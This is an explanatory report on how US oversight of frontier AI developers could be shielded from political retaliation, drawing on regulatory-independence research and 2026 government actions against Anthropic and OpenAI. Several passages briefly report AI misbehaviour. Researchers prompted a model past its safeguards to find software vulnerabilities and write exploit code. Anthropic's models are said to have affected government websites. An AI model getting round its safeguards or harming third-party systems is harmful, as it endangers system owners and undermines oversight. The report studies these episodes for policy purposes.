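# Insulating frontier AI oversight from political retaliation against individual developers

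## What does it mean to insulate AI oversight from political retaliation?

Insulating AI oversight from political retaliation means limiting, by law or institutional design, how far elected politicians can direct individual decisions about advanced AI models. Such decisions include whether a model passes a safety test, whether a company may supply it to foreigners and whether the government will buy it. The aim is to keep officials from using these decisions to punish companies that criticise them or insist on safety limits, or to reward loyal ones.

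The idea comes from older fields of regulation. Legislatures in many countries have given central banks, telecoms regulators and competition authorities some independence from ministers. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes how this model spread from a few sectors and countries to much of the world. AI oversight is far newer, and in the United States it depends largely on the discretion of the executive branch. In 2026 the federal government took steps against the developer Anthropic, citing security grounds, and critics called those steps retaliation.

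### Frontier developers and the government's levers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines the term more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because the frontier changes over time, the state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

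Few companies belong to this class. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2026) thinks the industry could settle into a handful of "national champion" companies with an outsized share of market value, prestige and government contracts. This small number makes AI oversight different from food inspection, where one hygiene code applies to thousands of restaurants and an official who bent it to hurt one of them would hurt many others. An AI evaluator examines one model from one company, and the result affects only that company. There may also be no comparable earlier case, since a new model can often do things that its predecessors could not.

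Governments can pressure these companies in at least five ways. One is testing before release. In the United States, a small centre in the Commerce Department evaluates new models from companies that volunteer. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not made it public as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A tester can hurt a company by working slowly, or by publishing its failures while withholding a rival's.

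A licence would go further, because a company would need permission to release a model or perhaps even to train one. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an "independent oversight body". Wilf-Townsend recounts that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023. No federal licence of this kind exists.

Export controls restrict the supply of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. For an online service, they can amount to a general ban. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, and the company had to withdraw them from everyone. The government can also use its own purchasing decisions. An agency can drop a supplier, or the Defense Department can apply a supply chain risk designation, which bars a company from defence work on security grounds. The supplier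 can then lose private customers that also sell to the military and fear for their own contracts.

Finally, a government can investigate a developer. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that both OpenAI and Anthropic were targets of a developing inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. An investigation costs a company money and takes up its attention even if it ends without charges.

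These levers differ in how much an official has to explain. A licensing decision under published criteria leaves a record that outsiders can check. Wilf-Townsend argues that with export controls, the executive can declare a model unfit for release and cite technical complexity or secrecy, and even experts in Congress will struggle to assess the claim.

### Retaliation, favouritism and capture

Political retaliation occurs when officials harm a company because of its speech, its stance or its perceived disloyalty, and the regulatory reason they give is not the real one. A minister who restricts a model because it helps criminals write malware has harmed the developer but has not retaliated, even if the minister also dislikes the developer's chief executive.

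Favouritism, the counterpart of retaliation, is lenient treatment that a company gets for its loyalty or connections. It is less visible than retaliation, since the beneficiary has no reason to complain, and it can be just as bad for safety if a dangerous model from a friendly company escapes scrutiny. It may also lead to what Wilf-Townsend, borrowing a phrase from the economist Luigi Zingales, calls the "Medici vicious circle", in which a company uses its market power to gain political power and then uses that to gain more market power. The next administration could favour a company that officials treat harshly today.

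Capture is control of a regulator by the industry it regulates. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, defines it as a regulator acting in the industry's interest rather than the public's. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) are stricter. They require that regulation move repeatedly away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself", so a regulator that helps an industry by mistake is not captured. They also distinguish between weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public still gains from it, and strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator.

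Insulating a regulator from politicians does not protect it from capture by industry, and may make capture more likely. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that the two kinds of independence trade off, so an agency with little independence from politicians can be expected to have considerable independence from industry. If they are right, anyone designing an agency to be free of ministers' control has to ask who else might gain influence over it.

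### Insulation and accountability

Insulation consists of rules that limit how far elected politicians can direct an oversight body's individual decisions. Datla and Revesz, in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, surveyed US agencies for the legal features meant to do this. These include multi-member leadership, partisan balance requirements, some control over the agency's own budget, and for-cause removal protection, which allows an official to be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. That protection is now in serious doubt in the United States because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss an FTC commissioner despite such a rule.

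The opposing worry is that an oversight body that politicians cannot direct will not be accountable to voters. Accountability is the duty of an oversight body to explain its decisions to someone who can correct or sanction it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes an actor that must explain and justify its conduct to a particular forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this standard, an agency that only publishes its test results is transparent but not accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine the results or respond to them.

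Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, while insulation mostly concerns the period before a decision, when a minister might ask for a certain result. An oversight body can therefore be free of instructions about a given model and still have to defend its decision afterwards. Accountability and insulation conflict over sanctions. Dismissal is the most direct sanction for a bad regulator, but a politician who can dismiss someone after a decision can also threaten to do so before it.

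Insulation is easiest to defend when it covers decisions about individual companies and leaves general policy to elected politicians, because voters who want stricter or looser AI rules have a fair claim to get them by winning elections. Wilf-Townsend favours more insulation but does not think absolute independence is achievable or even worth pursuing, because such an important industry needs public control.

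### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection from political direction that a legislature writes into law, while actual independence is the freedom an agency has in its daily work. To measure formal independence, Gilardi and Maggetti examine statutes for the length of the agency head's term, who appoints and dismisses the head, whether politicians can overturn decisions, where the budget comes from, and what powers the agency has. To measure actual independence, they look at factors such as partisan appointments, how often staff move between the agency and politics, and outside influence on regulation.

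In a sample of 16 European regulators, formal independence scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's had strong legal protection that did not seem to carry over into its work. But the sample is too small to show whether legal protection makes a difference. The estimated slope was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which is consistent both with legal protection having no effect and with actual independence rising point for point with it.

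Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used appointments of agency chief executives in Western Europe as a proxy for actual independence and found that formal independence was an important determinant of it. The rule of law and the number of veto players (actors who must consent to a change of policy) also mattered. Legal protection therefore probably helps most where officials already obey the law and power is divided, and even a well-drafted statute is probably less effective against a government inclined to ignore it.

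Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* argues, more bleakly, that the independence of US federal agencies was always partly an illusion. The European findings do not fully support that conclusion, but in AI testing, formal independence does differ from independence in practice. CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department, yet its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials interviewed by the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

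Independence of either kind is also weak evidence of competence. By Gilardi and Maggetti's account, Britain's Financial Services Authority had both kinds, yet it still drew public blame for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

### Why fear of punishment matters for safety

Governments learn much of what they know about AI hazards from the companies that build the models. A developer that expects punishment for speaking may keep quiet about a hazard. It may also drop limits it set on its own products that officials dislike, such as a refusal to let customers use them for mass surveillance.

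A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a company has discovered a weakness common to many AI systems, and that disclosing it would embarrass officials who have promised the public that the technology is safe. Let B be the benefit of disclosure to the company, p the chance that the government retaliates and L the loss if it does. A company that cares only about its expected profit speaks up if

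B > p × L

With a 5% chance of losing $2 billion, the right-hand side is $100 million, so the company will withhold any disclosure worth less than that to itself. B counts only the company's own benefit, so the company will withhold a warning that would bring it $40 million even if the warning would also spare the public $1 billion in damage. If better rules cut the chance of retaliation to 1%, the threshold falls to $20 million and the company will disclose the warning.

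Insulation mainly reduces p, and limits on the size of penalties reduce L. A legal duty to report also changes the calculation, by penalizing silence. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it defines such incidents narrowly; loss of control of a model counts only when it causes death or injury. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Companies can still choose whether to disclose much of what they know about hazards, and whether to criticize government policy.

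Banking offers some evidence that companies fear retaliation in practice. In *Concerns about Supervisory Retaliation*, Feldman (2012), then a senior official of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reported that banks were withholding feedback from their supervisors, at least partly because they feared retaliation. Feldman found the fear understandable, since supervisors have important powers over banks and deal with them repeatedly over many years. The Federal Reserve already prohibited retaliation, but that evidently had not reassured the banks enough. Frontier developers are in a similar position, though there are fewer of them, and they face some of the same agencies in every dispute.

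Figures on appeals also support this, though less firmly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has an ombudsman who hears appeals against examiners. American Banker's *Fear of retaliation stifles banks appeals to regulators*, an opinion article by a former regulator, counts 22 appeals in 2010–2012 against roughly 4,800 examinations, or about 0.5%. The count comes from research by Julie Andersen Hill, later published as *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015). Fear of retaliation could explain the low number, but so could examiners usually being right. Banks may also settle disputes informally. Global Data Review's *Regulators have "long memories"* (2022) found that most companies were reluctant to sue federal agencies because they feared the cost and backlash, but also that they could solve problems behind the scenes.

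Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both issued public warnings about the dangers of advanced AI in September 2026. Curi found that by October, lawmakers and White House advisers wished AI executives would stop talking about catastrophe, and that Senator Bernie Moreno had complained to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about "panic-inducing commentary". In an Associated Press story run by PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts said the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. If so, general warnings have a large B, which makes them consistent with the calculation. A company usually gets a much smaller B from reporting that its own model has misbehaved.

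An episode from the same autumn shows how hard it is to tell why a company stays silent. Amodei attended a meeting with President Trump in late September but did not mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company informed officials on October 8. One official told Curi that Anthropic was "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Fear of punishment could explain the delay, but so could an unfinished review or a wish to avoid bad publicity.

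### Telling retaliation from ordinary regulation

Discussions of retaliation often cast the target as a "safety-minded" company, but that label is contested. In *Security expert*, Crilly (2026) reported a specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own models were pure hype and that the company was positioning itself as the only one people can trust. By contrast, Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* treats the Defense Department's action against Anthropic as plain retaliation for its refusal to drop restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The case for insulation does not depend on settling this, because a company can face retaliation whatever its motives, and even a sincere company can release a dangerous model.

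A government may also have good reasons to act against one company alone. Wilf-Townsend criticizes how officials behaved in 2026 but accepts that they had clear grounds for concern about the wide release of tools that could increase cyberattacks. Officials lifted the June export controls after Anthropic added safeguards, as one would expect if the security concern was genuine. However, a company under enough pressure might add safeguards even if it thought them unnecessary.

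The most useful test is whether a similar company with different politics would receive the same treatment. Applying it means finding a competitor whose model has comparable capabilities and safeguards, checking how the government treated that company, and asking officials to justify any difference. The test can detect favouritism as well as retaliation, and it doesn't require knowing what officials were thinking. However, it provides only evidence of motive, not proof. Carpenter and Moss complain that people allege capture on the basis of a plausible story, and claims about motive need the same caution here, because unequal treatment may come from haste or from a regulator finding one problem before another.

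With so few developers, there may be no good comparison. The first company to reach a dangerous capability has no equal for a while, and the evidence that would show whether a rival was comparable may be secret. Wilf-Townsend writes only that the 2026 measures seem to concentrate on one company when its competitors "may be similarly situated". Standards published in advance help, because one can check whether the rule as written would have applied to any company that crossed the same threshold. The choice of comparison also matters. If officials investigated every developer that warned the public about AI, the retaliation would be visible only in a comparison with developers that had kept quiet.

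## What did the US government do to AI developers and its own AI testers in 2026?

Between January and November 2026, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from defence work, imposed export restrictions that led the company to withdraw two models, asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and brought the government's own AI testers under closer White House direction. Officials gave security or management reasons for most of this, and some of those reasons are good. Under the equal-treatment test, the case against the government is strongest for the Pentagon's action in March and much weaker for the export order in June.

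### The supply chain risk designation

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The contract prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. The instruction applied to AI contracts in general, not just Anthropic's.

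On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Military officials warned that if it didn't, they might label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to gain wider authority to use its products. Amodei refused on February 26. The German broadcaster DW quoted him calling the threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. The two positions are more compatible than he suggested, because a military that relies heavily on a product has more to fear from a supplier it does not trust.

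In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it was holding out because it considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and regarded mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. It also said that, to its knowledge, these two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. The government's case was about who decides how the military uses AI. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes a post in which President Trump accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

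That post appeared on February 27, about an hour before the deadline. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. He wrote that the company was endangering troops and national security, but he also referred to "Leftwing nut jobs". Fortune (2026) reported that he also called Anthropic "woke". Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

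Within days, on March 3, Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". The department made two designations under two statutes. Anthropic received notice on March 4, but its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026), states that a determination dated March 3 reached it only on March 19. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department also ended its contracts with Anthropic and forbade other contractors to use the company as a subcontractor on defence work. The Next Web's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026) reports that no American company had received the label before.

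Hegseth's announcement went further than the law. Anthropic understood it to mean that nobody who does business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Amodei (2026) writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter that arrived on March 4 covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts. For several days before that, Anthropic's customers knew only of the broader threat.

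Nearly all of this is documented in public posts, official letters and court filings, but the motive is disputed. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers told a July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. A buyer that cannot inspect a product has to rely on the supplier. Two appeals judges had found this persuasive at a hearing in May, suggesting that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were justification enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

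Every frontier model is opaque, so opacity cannot explain why only Anthropic received the label. The explanation has to be that the department lost trust in Anthropic, which happened during an argument about policy. People who think a supplier's open disagreement is a reasonable ground for distrust will see the designation as a security measure, and others will see it as retaliation. The courts have also split. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one.

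OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the action against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in remarks quoted by DW that the agreement included prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have wanted the same limits. Altman also said that the department already "reflects them in law and policy", so OpenAI's contract may do little more than restate existing rules, which would be consistent with "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would bind the department even where the law allowed the activity, and "human responsibility" is a looser standard than a ban on fully autonomous weapons. If the two companies did want the same limits, the department punished Anthropic for a position it accepted from OpenAI.

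So the comparison does not show that the department was unfair in choosing whose terms to accept. Any customer may drop a supplier over terms, but the label is a separate matter. *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin, who temporarily blocked the label in March, wrote that if the worry was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude". The government can partly answer this, because ending Anthropic's own contracts would not stop Claude from entering defence systems through a contractor. Its answer is weaker for the president's order to civilian agencies, because a dispute about autonomous weapons gives an agency that pays pensions no obvious reason to drop Claude. Together with the political insults and the threat of criminal consequences, this makes the evidence of retaliation stronger here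 than in any other event of the year.

### A director replaced within days

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, its AI testing centre, but replaced Burns almost at once. Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on April 23 that the department changed its mind during onboarding. The article first said that Burns would leave CAISI and was later corrected. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described Burns as "reportedly pushed out after just four days on the job".

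The department gave no real reason for the change. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised the new choice, Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. The change came seven weeks after the designation of Burns's former employer, but nobody has produced a document or a named witness linking the two.

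One could also reasonably object to Burns because someone who has just left a developer might go easy on its models or be hard on its rivals, and a government worried about industry capture could want a director from outside the industry. The department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it made the offer, so either it thought of this objection very late or someone else in the government raised it. Applying the equal-treatment test would require a similar candidate from another developer, such as Google or xAI, and there has not been one.

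Commerce did not need a reason, because CAISI has never had any legal independence. The department created it in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, and its director has no for-cause removal protection, so the only independence it could lose in 2026 was independence in practice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and announced that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Soon after Fall's appointment in 2026, the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department said it had also renegotiated the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the secretary's directives to CAISI and the president's AI action plan.

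### The June 2 order and the end of published evaluations

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring what new models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA makes the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The White House pulled that draft on May 21, after the president reportedly worried that it would slow American companies in their competition with China.

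The order treats all developers alike on its face. It also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or other permit for releasing a model. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, points out that the order doesn't mention what happens to a company that declines to take part. A developer that had watched the Pentagon dispute would probably not assume that it could decline without consequences.

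The order gave CAISI no leading role and listed NIST, its parent agency, only as a body to consult. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which recounts the story, says the instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

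The evidence for the instruction and its motive therefore comes from anonymous sources, but the evidence for the silence that followed does not. The Associated Press reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had already written to Cairncross on June 26, supporting the government's security aims but asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026).

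Security is a plausible reason for part of the halt, since a detailed account of how a model finds unknown software flaws, or of which prompts get past its safeguards, would help an attacker. It is a weaker reason for stopping every report, because the centre could have left out the dangerous details. The halt applied to all companies, so it wasn't retaliation against any one of them. But it does make retaliation and favouritism harder to detect, since outsiders would use published results to check whether similar models were treated similarly. It is uncertain how much outside scrutiny was lost, because the CAISI evaluations that Budd's letter cites all concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and would not have helped anyone compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

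### The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

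At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

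In his letter, Lutnick raised officials' general concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters (2026), which saw a copy. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks this concern had a factual basis in the public record, given what the models could reportedly do.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China. A private order to one company is therefore not in itself a sign of hostility. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for this letter's worldwide requirement, which covered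 every foreign person regardless of country or use. The department had also advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software, with no transfer of the underlying technology, is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.

Just Security noted that people were already speculating about a link between the export order and the Pentagon's designation. The best evidence for a link comes from Anthropic's own tests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. The government placed no export order on any of these models, which suggests that it may have singled Anthropic out.

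Those results come from a company with an obvious interest in them. Even if they are right, defeating GPT-5.5's safeguards only gives someone GPT-5.5, while fully defeating Fable 5's gives them Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. Officials who learned that researchers had got past the safeguards, and did not yet know how far, had reason to act quickly. They also left Anthropic's older models alone, which is hard to explain if the aim was to hurt the company.

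The evidence about who was involved supports the same conclusion, though it rests on anonymous sources. Axios does not describe Hegseth, who had publicly shown disdain for Anthropic, as a driver of the June order. Lutnick signed it, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking called Bessent, Amazon's point of contact, "the more reasonable actor". Bessent's concerns about the financial system had earlier helped reopen talks between the White House and Anthropic.

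Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials in Washington the following Monday. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote that the action raised questions for the whole American AI industry, although it concerned a single model. On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models, and on July 1 Anthropic restored access, 19 days after switching them off.

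By then Anthropic had trained a new filter with the government's help. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic accepted this inconvenience to its customers even though it maintained that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. It also promised the government wider pre-release access to future models, and computing power for testing and research.

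CAISI took part throughout. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was no longer publishing, so the public learned this from Anthropic, whose model the centre had tested.

### The request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. The government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model ahead of launch. The details came from an anonymous source, but OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. Its announcement said that it was starting with a limited preview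 "at their request" (quoted in Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026). Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Binding export control letter | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who could use the models | Nobody at first; trusted partners regained Mythos 5 after two weeks | A small group of partners known to the government |
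| Stated concern | Use by foreign military intelligence after a reported bypass | Security; "Mythos-like" capability, according to an anonymous source |
| Length | 19 days | 13 days |
| Officials involved | Commerce Secretary, with Treasury as Amazon's contact | National Cyber Director's office and the science policy office, with the Commerce Secretary |

The government treated OpenAI more gently, but OpenAI had also made things easier for the government. It had shown officials its model in advance, so they could ask for a delay before launch instead of issuing an emergency order afterwards. A delay would disappoint customers, but it wouldn't cut off access they already had. According to the Axios source, OpenAI's cooperation began before Anthropic withdrew its models. However, Anthropic had also worked with the government before its release. It said that officials, the UK's AI Security Institute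 and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

The pressure on OpenAI is fairly good evidence that the June measures were about capability. OpenAI had signed a Pentagon deal on the day Trump banned Anthropic, and it still had to wait. Officials may have restricted OpenAI partly to answer the already public charge that they had singled out Anthropic, but even that would have been a move towards equal treatment. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded to both episodes by warning that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

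The restriction ended after further tests by CAISI and meetings with officials. On July 7, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". A week earlier, Lutnick had posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

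The two statements can both be legally accurate, because the export order required Anthropic to get a licence and the request did not require OpenAI to get one. In practice, both companies waited until officials were satisfied before offering their best models to the public. A government that denies granting permission also avoids having to explain why one company got it sooner than another.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

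The June 2 order called for the classified tests and the voluntary framework within 60 days. OpenAI had accepted its delay as a short-term step while the government worked out "a repeatable process", and Anthropic had asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported.

By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit seeking the framework's release. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticized the framework. It also reported an allegation that the secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption, though nobody has shown that it does.

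Security justifies part of the secrecy. If the NSA published the exact tests that make a model "covered", a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and hostile states would learn what the agency considers dangerous. But the government could, without helping any attacker, publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it. Without those rules, outsiders cannot apply the equal-treatment test to any release after August, and a developer that waits longer than its rival may not know whether its model or its politics caused the delay.

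### CAISSI and the White House

In late September, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence, and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without saying how the government would check on them.

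On October 4, the president announced a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Under its charter, it must plan for threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Clayton promised a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. The three vice chairs include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that was reportedly developing an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. Hegseth is a member. The task force brings officials with powers over individual developers together with the president's political staff, though it is ordinary for a president to coordinate AI policy across departments.

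A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

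The same report quoted a senior Commerce official as saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If so, White House officials helped run it from about April, when Commerce replaced Burns. This would also explain why Cairncross was giving CAISI instructions about publication in June. The two men lead the offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so they could ask a company to delay a model and also help direct the centre whose tests would determine when the delay ended.

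The Associated Press report that ABC News carried on November 8 described a smaller change. Citing the two former officials, it mentioned only the informal reporting to a White House office and did not say that anyone had formally moved. It also showed that the centre had become weak in other ways. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. The centre was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

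Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions or soften its findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

The new arrangement changes little legally, because the president could already direct the commerce secretary, who could direct the centre. But it removes a layer of people who might have objected to an instruction about a particular company. None of the reports describes a case in which the White House altered a test result or ordered one for political reasons. However, while the centre's findings stay unpublished, such a case would probably become public only if someone leaked it.

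## Can courts protect a developer from retaliation?

Courts can stop some retaliation, but they are slow and depend heavily on officials having put their motives in writing. In August 2026, a judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had excluded the company over a contract term. That exclusion was still in force in late November.

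### The legal tests

A company that sues for retaliation under the First Amendment must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that officials did something harmful enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for what they did. The burden then moves to the government, which can still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Showing that it *could* have done so is not enough, as Judge Rita Lin explains in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

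Suppose a developer criticises the president and, a week later, an agency delays its model. The timing is evidence of motive. But if the agency can show that it delays every model that fails the same test, the developer loses, even if officials were glad to delay this one.

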